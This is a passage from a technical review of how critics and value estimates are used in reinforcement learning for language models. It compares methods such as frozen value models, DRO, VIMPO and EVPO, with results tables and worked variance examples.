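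Venkatraman and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ throughout, so any benefit had to come from lower variance. They trained 4-billion-parameter models in four settings with checked rewards, after only 20 steps of value pretraining. The privileged critic gave the highest final training reward in all four, averaged over two or three runs, and explained more of the variance in returns than the ordinary critic. The largest gain was on Sudoku, where the privileged critic could compare a partly filled grid with the finished one, while an ordinary critic has to work out much of the solution itself. On a task of predicting program inputs and outputs, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean, and a critic given the other three responses and their rewards did better than both.

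A perfect critic would make the same predictions without this information. A Sudoku puzzle determines its solution, and the prompt and the policy already determine anything a critic could learn about the current response from other responses. Real critics are limited, so the information helped by making their task easier.

Qi and colleagues had mixed results with the same idea, so better predictions from the critic do not guarantee a better policy. Showing the critic reference answers improved the reward and the AIME score on the set of 40,300 problems. On the set of 1,460, it sped up learning but made overfitting start earlier. With the rubric judge, showing the critic the rubric raised explained variance without improving the reward, possibly because the task was already easy.

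Two untested ways of giving the critic extra information look promising for preference rewards. The critic could be given the scores of other responses to the same prompt, which would show the arbitrary level that a reward model gives to that prompt. If different people or judge models score different responses, the critic could also be told in advance who will score this one. Unlike a Sudoku solution, the judge's identity can't be worked out from the prompt, so even a perfect critic could use it to predict the verdict better. The judge would have to be assigned independently of the response.

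### Failures, repairs and evidence

The table lists each repair with its most direct test. The rubric experiment tested BPCO as a whole, so it is evidence for the bound and raw advantages together, not for each separately.

| Failure | Repair | Evidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critic copied from a reward model underrates unfinished responses | Value pretraining | *VAPO*: AIME score of 60 with it, 11 without | Checked |
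| Critic targets contain little of the final reward | $\lambda = 1$ for the critic, a separate value for the policy | *VAPO*: 60 with it, 33 without | Checked |
| A fixed $\lambda$ suits only some response lengths | $\lambda$ that depends on length | *VAPO*: 60 with it, 45 without | Checked |
| Predictions leave the reward range | Bounded output | Qi and colleagues: slower learning and a lower AIME score without it | Checked; rubric judge for the full recipe |
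| Normalisation enlarges small advantages | Raw advantages | Qi and colleagues: less overfitting in the small test, a modest gain in the larger one | Checked; rubric judge for the full recipe |
| The critic never sees truncated responses | Exclude them only from the policy's update | Zhou and colleagues: truncation approached 100% when both networks excluded them | Checked, continuous score |
| Noisy prompts dominate critic updates | Divide the loss by the standard deviation of returns | Zhou and colleagues: lasting collapse without it when the critic took four updates per batch | Checked, continuous score |
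| A new output layer dominates the gradient | Very small initial weights | Shen and colleagues: early loss of 0.45 instead of 0.72 | Checked |
| Pretraining data lacks long, correct responses | Responses from several policies | Shen and colleagues: faster learning, but the amount of data also differed | Checked |
| A full-sized critic is expensive | Two small critics trained on different responses | Liu and colleagues: 20% less peak memory than PPO | Checked |
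| The critic lacks useful information | Show it a reference answer, a rubric or other responses | Venkatraman and colleagues: higher reward in four settings; Qi and colleagues: no gain from the rubric | Checked; rubric judge |

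## Can values be learned without training a critic alongside the policy?

A developer can get values without training a critic alongside the policy. The developer can pretrain a value model on preference data and freeze it, derive values from the policy's own probabilities, keep a running average for each prompt, or read a prediction from the policy's internal activations. All of these avoid most of the compute and memory that an online critic requires. But a value is a forecast of what a particular policy will score, and the policy changes during training, so a method must either update its forecasts as the policy changes or use outdated ones.

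### Pretraining a value model and freezing it

In standard RLHF, the critic learns about preferences only by training on the reward model's scores. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, argue that this training step is redundant. Reinforcement learning adds no new preference judgements, so an online critic can't learn more about preferences than the reward model's training data contains. They call a reward model plus an online critic "informationally equivalent" to a value model trained directly on the same data. Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization, trains that value model once and freezes it before reinforcement learning begins.

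The model predicts $Q(c, s, a)$, the expected return after the policy adds token $a$ to the text $s$. The extra input $c$ is a sample of the policy's answers to other questions, which indicates whose writing the model is evaluating. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_t + \gamma\, Q_\phi(c, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q_\phi(c, s_t, a_t)\big)^2\Big],$$

with $\gamma = 1$. At the last token, the prediction has to match the response's score. At every earlier token it has to match the next prediction, so the score reaches the start of the response only through a chain of predictions.

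The scores come from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several models answer each prompt and every answer has a rating. Pairwise choices also work, with a score of +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the other. In one comparison, a value model trained on these ±1 labels ranked 67% of test pairs correctly, compared with 64% for one trained on reward-model scores. The labels average zero on every prompt, so they also avoid the arbitrary differences in score level that a reward model can introduce between prompts.

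During reinforcement learning, PPO's clipped objective uses $Q$ as the advantage, and no reward model scores the rollouts. The frozen model therefore replaces both the reward and the critic, and its errors change the average update. The update depends more on the frozen model than GAE with $\lambda = 0$ depends on its critic, because GAE still uses the actual score at the last token.

The information argument is correct that new rollouts contain no new preference judgements, but it omits that they show how the current policy tends to continue a given text. The value of an unfinished response depends on that. Huang, Wang and colleagues argue that rewards in open-ended tasks hardly depend on the policy, since a finished answer is equally good whoever wrote it, but this reasoning applies only to finished answers.

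Their equivalence lemma assumes that the frozen value and the value derived from the reward model both lie within $\epsilon$ of $Q^\pi$, the true value for the current policy. The two estimates then differ by at most $2\epsilon$, so they give similar gradients. But the lemma doesn't show that a frozen model stays close to $Q^\pi$ as $\pi$ changes, and that remains in doubt.

### Win rates and costs

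All the experiments used preference-style rewards. The table gives win rates in percent on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, two benchmarks in which a judge model compares responses with those of a fixed opponent.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.4 / 8.2 | 10.3 / 9.8 | 12.6 / 17.1 | 20.6 / 34.4 |
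| PPO | 13.5 / 11.5 | 11.7 / 11.1 | 19.4 / 19.6 | 36.3 / 35.0 |
| GRPO | 13.4 / 10.9 | 10.4 / 10.3 | 21.8 / 27.2 | 34.1 / 35.2 |
| Decoupled Value Policy Optimization | 15.1 / 12.3 | 11.8 / 11.3 | 24.7 / 27.4 | 39.2 / 42.6 |

The frozen value model did best in every comparison, but its lead over PPO ranged from 0.1 to 7.8 points. The published PPO settings list neither value pretraining nor a separate $\lambda$ for the critic, so the larger leads may be partly due to a weak PPO critic. The runs with the two Instruct models still relied on a reward model, because an existing one was used to label the value model's training data.

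The savings in memory and time are clearer. On eight A100 GPUs, memory per GPU was 34% lower than with PPO for the 3-billion-parameter model (27.5 GB, down from 41.4 GB) and 23% lower for the 8-billion-parameter model (60.5 GB, down from 79.0 GB). The paper's headline figure of 30–40% is too high for the larger model. Time per step fell by 43% and 32%, respectively. Compared with GRPO, which generated five responses per prompt, memory use was only 2% to 6% lower, but steps were 17% to 41% faster.

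### When the policy moves away from the data

A frozen value model estimates expected scores under the policies that generated its training data. Suppose, with invented scores, that an unusual opening leads either to a good response scoring 0.8 or to a poor one scoring 0.2. Those policies continued it well 25% of the time, so its frozen value is 0.35, while a conventional opening is worth 0.5. After some training, the current policy continues the unusual opening well 90% of the time, which raises its true value to 0.74. The frozen model still gives it 0.35, so updates keep making the better opening less probable. An online critic could learn the higher value from new rollouts.

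In principle, the program could solve this by replacing the input $c$ with recent answers from the current policy. But the paper describes the training examples as a prompt, a response and a score, with no sample of the policy's answers, and later calls the value model "policy-agnostic". The value model therefore probably predicts something close to an average over the models in UltraFeedback.

Huang, Wang and colleagues tested the value model's robustness on new data. With Llama 3 8B, it correctly ranked 68.1% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs and 63.3% of pairs from the HH dialogues. The critic from a finished PPO run scored 60.6% and 57.5%. These results show some robustness to new prompts, but neither dataset consists of text from a policy that training has changed. The comparison also disadvantages PPO's critic, which learned to predict its own policy's returns rather than to rank other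 models' answers.

Their test of the KL penalty is more relevant, because a weaker penalty lets the policy move further. When they lowered the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.01, Arena-Hard fell from 39.2 to 37.5 and AlpacaEval 2 from 42.6 to 41.7, while the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point scale for conversations, rose from 7.72 to 8.50. So training did not collapse, but it was short. The 8-billion-parameter base model reached its best performance after about 800 steps. In the longer mathematics runs of Shen and colleagues, very long responses went from nearly always failing to mostly succeeding, and a value model frozen at the start would not reflect that change.

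Huang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail when the policy changes a lot, and suggest periodically refreshing the value model with new preference data. Fresh rollouts scored by an existing reward model should also help, since the frozen model lacks information about the policy. With either kind of update, the critic would be training online, but less often than one trained alongside the policy.

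### Learning a policy and a value function from single ratings

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) generates no rollouts at all. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, designed it for data such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, where each example is a prompt, one response and a score. They start from the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$:

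$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-V^*(x))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(x) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

$V^*$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r - V^* = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and DRO trains a policy and a value network together to satisfy this equation on the data:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,V) = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2\Big].$$

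Suppose the reference model writes only two responses, equally often, with scores of 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. Then $V^*$ is 0.62, above the mean score of 0.5, and the optimal policy writes the two responses with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. If $V$ were fixed at 0, the equation would require probabilities of 1.36 and 0.5, which no policy can have.

So the value function here is not just a baseline. A baseline drops out of the average update because the responses come from the policy itself, whereas DRO's responses come from some other source $\mu$. If $\pi_V$ is the policy that results from an imperfect $V$, and $V^{\pi_V}$ is the value function that would fit that policy best, then

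$$\Big|\log\frac{\pi_V(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\Big| \le \frac{2}{\beta}\max_{y}\Big|\big(V^{\pi_V}(x)-V(x)\big)\Big(1-\frac{\pi_V(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\Big)\Big|.$$

If the data were sampled from $\pi_V$, the second factor would be zero and errors in $V$ would do no harm, as with an ordinary baseline. Those errors matter more the further the data are from the policy.

Richemond and colleagues prove that the loss has a unique minimum if the data cover every response the reference model could generate. This assumption fails when there is only one response per prompt. The loss can then reach zero with $V(x)$ equal to each observed rating and the policy still identical to the reference model, so the policy has learned nothing. To avoid this, the value network has to generalise across prompts instead of memorising ratings. The experiments used UltraFeedback, which has several responses per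 prompt, so this problem was less severe than it would be with the user logs that motivate the method.

On UltraFeedback, a judge model preferred DRO's responses to the starting model's in 78.9% of comparisons for a 770-million-parameter T5 model and 81.5% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Against Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also learns from single ratings but has no value network, DRO won 63.4% and 57.5% of comparisons, respectively. In shorter runs, DRO won 76.6% against the starting model when the policy and value networks were separate, but only 55.5% when the policy and value shared a network. Using a single value for the whole batch, with separate networks, gave 72.1%. The ratings are preference-style, so these results are directly relevant to preference training, although the models are small and DRO learns offline, unlike PPO.

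*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) points out that DRO is also limited because it treats the whole response as one action. If a developer has ratings for individual steps, DRO can only add them up, which discards the information about which step received which rating. No information is lost if the only rating is for the finished response.

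### Is DRO's joint training unstable?

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, argue that training the two networks together is unstable, because errors in the value network bias the policy and the policy's changes alter what the value network has to learn. Their alternative, Reward Partitioning Optimization, keeps DRO's equation but replaces the value network with a sum over the rated responses $y_j$ to the same prompt:

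$$\hat V(x) = \beta\log\sum_j \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)\,e^{r_j/\beta}.$$

This formula has a serious problem. The true $V^*$ averages over everything the reference model might write, but the sum includes only responses in the dataset. Substituting $\hat V$ into the equation for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi(y_i\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)\,e^{r_j/\beta}},$$

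so the target policy puts all its probability on the rated responses. If a prompt has only one, its target probability is 1 whatever its rating. If a prompt has two, with scores of 1 and 0, and the reference model writes each with probability one in a million, the targets at $\beta = 1$ are again 0.73 and 0.27. Training then makes even the worse response hundreds of thousands of times more probable. Taken as written, the method resembles supervised fine-tuning on the dataset, with ratings that only affect how it divides probability among responses to the same prompt.

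The evidence that DRO is unstable is also thin. Faye and colleagues infer instability from DRO's design and don't measure it. When Richemond and colleagues varied the value network's learning rate fifty-fold in the original experiments, DRO's win rate over the starting model stayed between 76.8% and 79.1%, a narrower range than one would expect from a fragile method.

Reward Partitioning Optimization beat DRO in 83% to 85% of comparisons according to one judge model and 65% to 75% according to another. But it beat the starting model almost as often, in 83% to 84% and 64% to 73% of comparisons respectively, so DRO seems to have been little better than the starting model in this replication. In the original work, DRO won about 80% of comparisons against its starting model. A poor reproduction of DRO would explain the difference. Removing the value network also did not guarantee stability. With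 $\beta = 0.1$ and the 783-million-parameter model, the win rate over the starting model averaged 59.5%, with a standard deviation of 19.6 points.

### A value implied by the policy's probabilities

DRO's equation links rewards, values and the policy's log-ratio to a reference model for whole responses. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, derive a similar link for single tokens, which lets them calculate token-level advantages without a value network. They assume that the optimal policy maximises, in every state, the expected return minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The solution is

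$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - \beta\log Z(s),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Now average the second equation over tokens drawn from $\pi^*$. The left side becomes $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}^*(s)$, the divergence in that state, and $Q^*(s,a)$ becomes $V^*(s)$, which gives $\beta\log Z(s) = V^*(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}^*(s)$. Adding a token fully determines the next state, so without discounting $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$. Substituting both,

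$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}^*(s_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The right side is the GAE advantage at $\lambda = 0$, and the left side needs only the probabilities of two language models. Summing over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves $R - V^*(s_0)$, where $R$ is the final reward. VIMPO estimates $V^*(s_0)$ by the mean reward $\bar R$ of eight responses to the prompt and trains the policy to match:

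$$\mathcal{L}_V = \frac12\Big[\sum_t\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(s_t)\Big) - (R-\bar R)\Big]^2.$$

The program treats the KL term as a constant when it differentiates this loss. It also adds PPO's clipped objective, using the left side of the identity as each token's advantage.

The identity is exact only for the optimal policy, but VIMPO applies it to the current one. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every implied advantage is zero, and the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_V$ gives every token in a response the same weight, much as GRPO does. Differences between tokens enter through the PPO term, which favours tokens whose probability has already risen relative to the reference model. If early updates raised the probability of the wrong tokens, the PPO term would amplify the mistake.

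The policy may also stay far from the optimum. Kang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.0005$. If half the responses in a group are correct, a correct one has $R - \bar R = 0.5$, and the equation holds only if its summed log-ratio exceeds the summed KL by 1,000.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with checked answers averaged 39.5% on four benchmarks with VIMPO and 37.4% with GRPO. With 25% of the training rewards flipped at random, the averages after 200 steps were 35.9% and 32.2%. Random flips resemble an inconsistent judge more than a frozen reward model, so the second result is encouraging mainly for rewards based on binary verdicts. Both results come from one run per method, and neither includes a comparison with PPO.

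The derivation holds for any reward, and subtracting $\bar R$ cancels a reward model's arbitrary offset for each prompt. Preference training also tends to use a stronger penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Ziegler and colleagues chose for news summaries, a score 0.5 above the group mean requires a difference of only 5, so the identity might be a better approximation there. However, VIMPO still needs a group of responses for every prompt, and computing the exact KL requires both models' full next-token distributions.

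### A running average for each prompt

If a program returns to the same prompts many times, it can remember how well the policy did on them. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep two discounted counts for each prompt, successes $n^+$ and failures $n^-$. After a response with reward $r$ of 0 or 1, they update

$$n^+ \leftarrow \rho\,n^+ + r, \qquad n^- \leftarrow \rho\,n^- + (1-r), \qquad \hat v = \frac{n^+}{n^+ + n^-}, \qquad \rho = 2^{-D/D_{\text{half}}}.$$

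$D$ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that last answered the prompt, and $D_{\text{half}}$ is the divergence at which old evidence loses half its weight (within set limits on $\rho$). Suppose the success and failure counts are 6 and 2, so $\hat v = 0.75$, and the next response fails. If the policy has not changed, the estimate falls to 6/9 = 0.67. If it has changed enough for $\rho = 0.5$, the old counts are first halved to 3 and 1, and the estimate falls to 3/5 = 0.60. This lets the estimate adapt to a changing policy without a second network.

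The advantage uses the value estimate from before the update. That estimate can't depend on the current response, so using it as a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. The program then normalises advantages across the batch. After an initial estimate from eight responses, one response per prompt is enough.

Xu and Ding trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, using verifiable rewards. In GRPO, the share of responses that provided no learning signal, because every response in their group received the same reward, rose from about 60% to over 80%. The running estimate removed nearly half the variance of the raw rewards. Averaged over five competitions, majority voting among 32 answers scored 63.8% with the new method and 60.4% with GRPO, but single-answer accuracy was almost equal, at 56.0% and 55.7%. The new method also chose prompts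 of medium difficulty more often, so even the gain in voting may not come from the baseline alone.

For rewards other than 0 and 1, Xu and Ding propose an ordinary moving average, $\hat v \leftarrow \hat v + \eta(r-\hat v)$. With a reward model, this average would include the prompt's arbitrary score level, which a critic has to infer from the text. But continuous scores rarely tie, so GRPO wastes fewer groups in preference training, and a moving average has less to improve. Preference training may also use each prompt only once or twice, which gives the average few scores to update on. Eight initial responses for each of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts would have meant scoring about 250,000 responses before the first update.

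### Reading the value from the policy's activations

A separate critic has to learn how hard a prompt is for the policy, starting either from scratch or from a copied network. The policy's activations may already contain that information. Choi and colleagues predict the reward with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of features. The features are the policy's activations near the end of the prompt and near the end of its reasoning, plus measures of how uncertain it was about each token. The forward pass already computes these features, so the probe adds very little computation. They refit the probe during training on a buffer of recent responses, and its accuracy stayed stable as the policy changed.

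A probe's prediction from the activations of a finished response is not a valid baseline for that response. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, and the probe predicts 0.8 from the activations of a correct response and 0.2 from those of a wrong one. Using these predictions as baselines shrinks the advantages from ±0.5 to ±0.2, and the advantages shrink most where the activations are most informative. Among equally good responses, the one with the lowest prediction would get the highest advantage.

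Choi and colleagues avoid this with a cross-rollout construction, which swaps the activations between two independent responses. A correct response then gets a baseline of 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, so its average advantage is 0.5 again. The probe also learns to predict the other response's reward, so its target is the policy's expected reward on the prompt, not the correctness of the response whose activations it receives.

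In tests on seven mathematics benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter model, the starting score was 25.8.

| Source of the baseline | Responses per prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the same response | 1 | 40.7 |
| Activations from the prompt only | 1 | 47.5 |
| PPO with a critic as large as the policy | 1 | 49.3 |
| Activations from the other response | 2 | 50.1 |

Breaking the independence condition lowered the score by 9.4 points, a rare direct measurement of how a biased baseline affects a language model. The probe led PPO by only 0.8 points, so the stronger argument for it is that it uses fewer computing resources. When trained on six kinds of task, the method averaged 58.1, compared with 56.4 for RLOO, with both using two responses per prompt. The gap was similar on a second model, at 49.9 against 48.3.

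All of these rewards came from automatic checks, and Choi and colleagues leave open whether activations can predict the noisier grades of judges and rubrics. The cross-rollout construction works for any reward, but the probe may not work for reward-model scores. A policy's activations can reflect how likely it is to solve a problem, while a reward model's score level for a prompt comes from a different network. The probe could learn the part of that level due to topic or length. RLOO with two responses cancels the level exactly, so RLOO's disadvantage against the probe could shrink or reverse in preference training.

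## When does a critic add noise instead of removing it?

A critic that serves only as a baseline adds noise when its errors vary more than the true values it estimates. Subtracting a constant would then give steadier updates. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that explained variance is negative exactly when this happens, and that a training program can calculate it from numbers it already has. The algebra holds for any reward, but the experiments used only verifiable rewards. The test is less reliable in preference training because the score levels of reward models are arbitrary.

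### The explained-variance boundary

Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and the only reward arrives at the end, so the advantage is the return $G$ minus the critic's prediction $\hat V(s)$. The return is the state's true value plus sampling noise, and the prediction is the true value plus the critic's error. The boundary depends on three variances:

- $P_A$ is the variance of the critic's error.
- $P_B$ is the variance of the true values across states.
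- $R$ is the average variance of the return around the true value, which comes from randomness in the rest of the response.

The sampling noise averages to zero in every state, and the critic's error depends only on the state, so the two are uncorrelated and their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = P_B + R, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(G-\hat V) = P_A + R,$$

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G-\hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + R}.$$

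With a constant baseline, the advantage has variance $P_B + R$. The critic replaces $P_B$ with $P_A$, so it reduces the variance only if $P_A < P_B$. The sampling noise $R$ brings explained variance closer to zero but can't change its sign.

In the earlier example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, $P_B$ is 0.16 and $R$ is 0.09. A perfect critic therefore has an explained variance of 0.64, the highest possible for a critic that reads only the prompt. A modest explained variance may thus reflect unpredictable outcomes instead of a bad critic. A critic with an error variance of 0.2 gives an advantage variance of 0.29, compared with 0.25 when using the overall mean as the baseline, so its explained variance is −0.16. A critic can have this error variance without making absurd-looking predictions, for example by predicting about 0.45 for the easy prompt and 0.55 for the hard one.

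### What a noisy critic does to training

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of critic noise on FrozenLake, a game in which the model crosses a small grid with holes and only a third of its moves go in the intended direction. They trained a model to convergence with 200 steps of PPO, then added independent random noise to every output of the critic and trained for another 150 steps. The critic's predictions averaged about 0.5 in magnitude. Success fell steadily as the noise's standard deviation rose from 0.3 to 10, and at 10 it collapsed completely.

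The noise was independent of the policy's choices and $\lambda$ was 1, so the average update stayed correct and the damage must have come from variance. But the noise levels are too coarse to show that the harm begins at an explained variance of zero. A return of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so if we ignore a small penalty for malformed output, noise with a standard deviation of 1 already lowers explained variance to −3 or lower, and a standard deviation of 10 lowers it to about −400 or lower.

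In another game, Sokoban, the model pushes a box onto a target. Explained variance stayed near or below zero for roughly the first 150 of 500 training steps, while gradients were large and success was low and erratic. Early training can be unstable for other reasons, so Pan and colleagues also tried two interventions on both games:

- In the cold-start test, the batch mean replaced the critic in the advantages for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and 25 on FrozenLake, while the critic kept training.
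- In the warm-up test, the critic trained alone for 200 steps before the policy's first update.

Both made learning faster and steadier. The cold-start result is the better evidence because it required no extra rollouts, whereas the warm-up used as many steps as the whole FrozenLake run. Each comparison used a single random seed.

### Switching between the critic and the mean

Explained Variance Policy Optimization (EVPO) trains a critic throughout, but uses it as the baseline only when explained variance is above zero. Otherwise, it subtracts the mean return. If the measured explained variance has the correct sign, the advantage variance is $R + \min(P_A, P_B)$, the lower of the variances the two baselines would give. The critic takes up memory even when its predictions aren't used.

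Pan and colleagues compared EVPO with fixed choices on the two games, on WebShop (finding and buying a product that fits an instruction) and on competition mathematics. The mathematics model had 7 billion parameters, and the other models had 3 billion. StarPO-S is a PPO variant that drops the rollouts with the least reward variance, and DAPO is a GRPO variant that resamples groups whose rewards are all equal. The table gives success rates in percent.

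| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 33.2 |
| PPO | 31.4 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| StarPO-S | 45.5 | 35.9 | 17.8 | 37.1 |
| GRPO | 15.6 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 37.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 38.5 |
| EVPO | 60.4 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 41.6 |

EVPO did best on every task, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Each figure is the best validation score from any point in training, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. Each score comes from 32 queries, each sampled 16 times, so at a success rate of 40% the standard error is between 2 and 9 points, depending on how similar the 16 results for a query are. EVPO's 3-point lead on mathematics could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for its 15-point lead on Sokoban. The comparison with GRPO is less reliable than the one with PPO, because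 the researchers chose each task's learning rate by how much PPO improved on the starting model. GRPO barely improved on Sokoban, and a different learning rate might have helped it.

As expected, EVPO used the mean often at first on Sokoban, WebShop and mathematics, and less as the critic improved. On FrozenLake, this trend reversed around step 80, when learning stalled. Pan and colleagues also tried thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, but zero worked best. Higher thresholds led to a collapse late in training, and lower ones slowed early training.

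### Errors that explained variance does not detect

Adding the same number to all of a critic's predictions leaves explained variance unchanged, because a constant shift doesn't change the variance of the critic's errors. Suppose a critic for the two-prompt example gets the difference between the prompts exactly right but predicts 0.5 too much for both, giving 1.4 and 0.6. Its explained variance is still 0.64, the maximum, so EVPO would keep using it. But its mean squared advantage is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from the overall mean.

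Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's average advantage, which removes an offset that all prompts share but not one that differs between prompts. A critic has offsets that differ between prompts when it hasn't fully learned a reward model's arbitrary score levels. Comparing the critic's mean squared error with that of the alternative baseline would be a better test of whether the critic adds noise, because squared errors include offsets.

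The result also depends on which returns are included. The Sokoban measurements pool all 128 rollouts in a batch, but EVPO's published algorithm calculates explained variance separately for each prompt's group of responses. With pooled returns, a critic with zero explained variance only matches the overall mean, whereas GRPO and RLOO use each prompt's own mean as the baseline. In the two-prompt example, using the mean of the seven other responses as the baseline gives a mean squared advantage of 0.103. To beat that, a critic that reads only the prompt needs an error variance below 0.013, which corresponds to a pooled explained variance above 0.59. A critic with a pooled explained variance of 0.3 would beat the overall mean but do clearly worse than the group mean.

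Reward-model scores can inflate the pooled explained variance even further. Suppose scores vary around each prompt's average with a variance of 0.03, and the reward model adds 0 to every score on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, which contributes a variance of 2.25. A critic that estimates prompt averages with an error variance of 0.1 then has an explained variance of 0.94, but its mean squared advantage is 0.13, more than four times the 0.03 that would remain after subtracting each prompt's exact average.

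Calculating explained variance within each group fixes this comparison but creates other problems. All the responses start from the same prompt, so the critic can raise explained variance only by predicting how partial responses will turn out, not by predicting the prompt's average. If its predictions for a prompt are all too high or too low by the same amount, the measure misses the error. The samples are also small. When the success rate is 0.1, 43% of groups of eight contain no successes, so their returns have zero variance and explained variance is undefined. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they give no guarantee for finite batches, and that learned reward models may behave differently from their tasks.

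The switch can also bias the update, because EVPO chooses the baseline using the same returns that it then evaluates. For example, a group might have one success and one failure, with a critic that randomly predicts 0.4 for one response and 0.6 for the other. If the success gets the 0.6, explained variance is positive, so EVPO uses the critic and the advantages are ±0.4. If the success gets the 0.4, explained variance is negative, so EVPO uses the group mean and the advantages are ±0.5 instead of the critic's ±0.6. The advantages average ±0.45 with the switch but ±0.5 with the critic alone, because the switch keeps the critic's predictions only when they happen to match the outcomes. This breaks the condition, discussed by Choi and colleagues, that a baseline must be independent of the response it evaluates. The bias is probably small when one decision covers 128 rollouts, and larger when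 each group of eight gets its own decision.

### When lower variance does not mean better learning

Correctly choosing the baseline with lower variance may still not produce the better policy. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Beyond variance reduction* with a choice between three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. They used the natural policy gradient, which adjusts the update for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. For a simple policy with one parameter per action, this means dividing the advantage by the chosen action's probability.

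In one experiment, shifting the minimum-variance baseline up or down by 0.5 raised the variance equally. Some runs with the lower baseline settled permanently on the action worth 0.7, while all 15 runs with the higher one found the best action. The minimum-variance baseline also sometimes led to the worse action. The researchers prove that this can happen with positive probability, and that a different baseline with higher variance always leads to the best action.

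When the baseline is below 0.7, the reward for the second-best action, choosing that action gives a positive advantage, so the policy becomes more likely to choose it again and less likely to try the best action. A high baseline makes the policy less likely to repeat the action it has just taken, so it keeps exploring. Chung and colleagues saw similar behaviour with the plain policy gradient, although they also proved a convergence result in its favour.

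*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that, for the natural policy gradient, the value function helps by making updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance. The variance of the estimates is unbounded with or without a baseline. Without one, the policy can settle permanently on a worse action, but with the true value as the baseline and a suitably controlled learning rate, it converges to the best action with probability 1.

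These theorems concern small problems in which each action has its own parameter, so they don't predict how often a language model would get stuck. But they suggest that the direction of a critic's offset matters. In the two-prompt example, offsets of +0.5 and −0.5 give the same explained variance and mean squared advantage. With the negative offset, however, the critic predicts −0.4 for the hard prompt, so even a failure gets an advantage of +0.4. A critic that still predicts too low a value for a prompt the reward model scores highly would likewise reinforce whatever the policy wrote.

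The boundary also does not account for bias from bootstrapping. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) separates the noise in an update from the angle between the average update and the true gradient. When $\lambda$ is below 1, an inaccurate critic can reduce the noise but widen the angle, even when its explained variance is positive.

### Mixing the critic with the group mean

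A hard switch also discards useful predictions. If the errors of the critic with variance 0.2 are unrelated to the true values, a baseline with 44% weight on the critic and 56% on the overall mean has a mean squared advantage of 0.18. The critic alone gives 0.29 and the mean alone 0.25. The mixture works better because the two baselines make different mistakes. The general formula is

$$R + \frac{P_A P_B}{P_A + P_B}, \qquad \text{with weight } \frac{P_B}{P_A+P_B} \text{ on the critic}.$$

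Pan and colleagues derive this mixture from the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements. They use a switch instead because the formula requires the true values, which are unknown. The formula also assumes that the errors are unrelated, which explained variance doesn't measure. The critic that predicts 0.45 for the easy prompt and 0.55 for the hard one has almost the same explained variance, but it should get no weight because it ranks the prompts in the wrong order.

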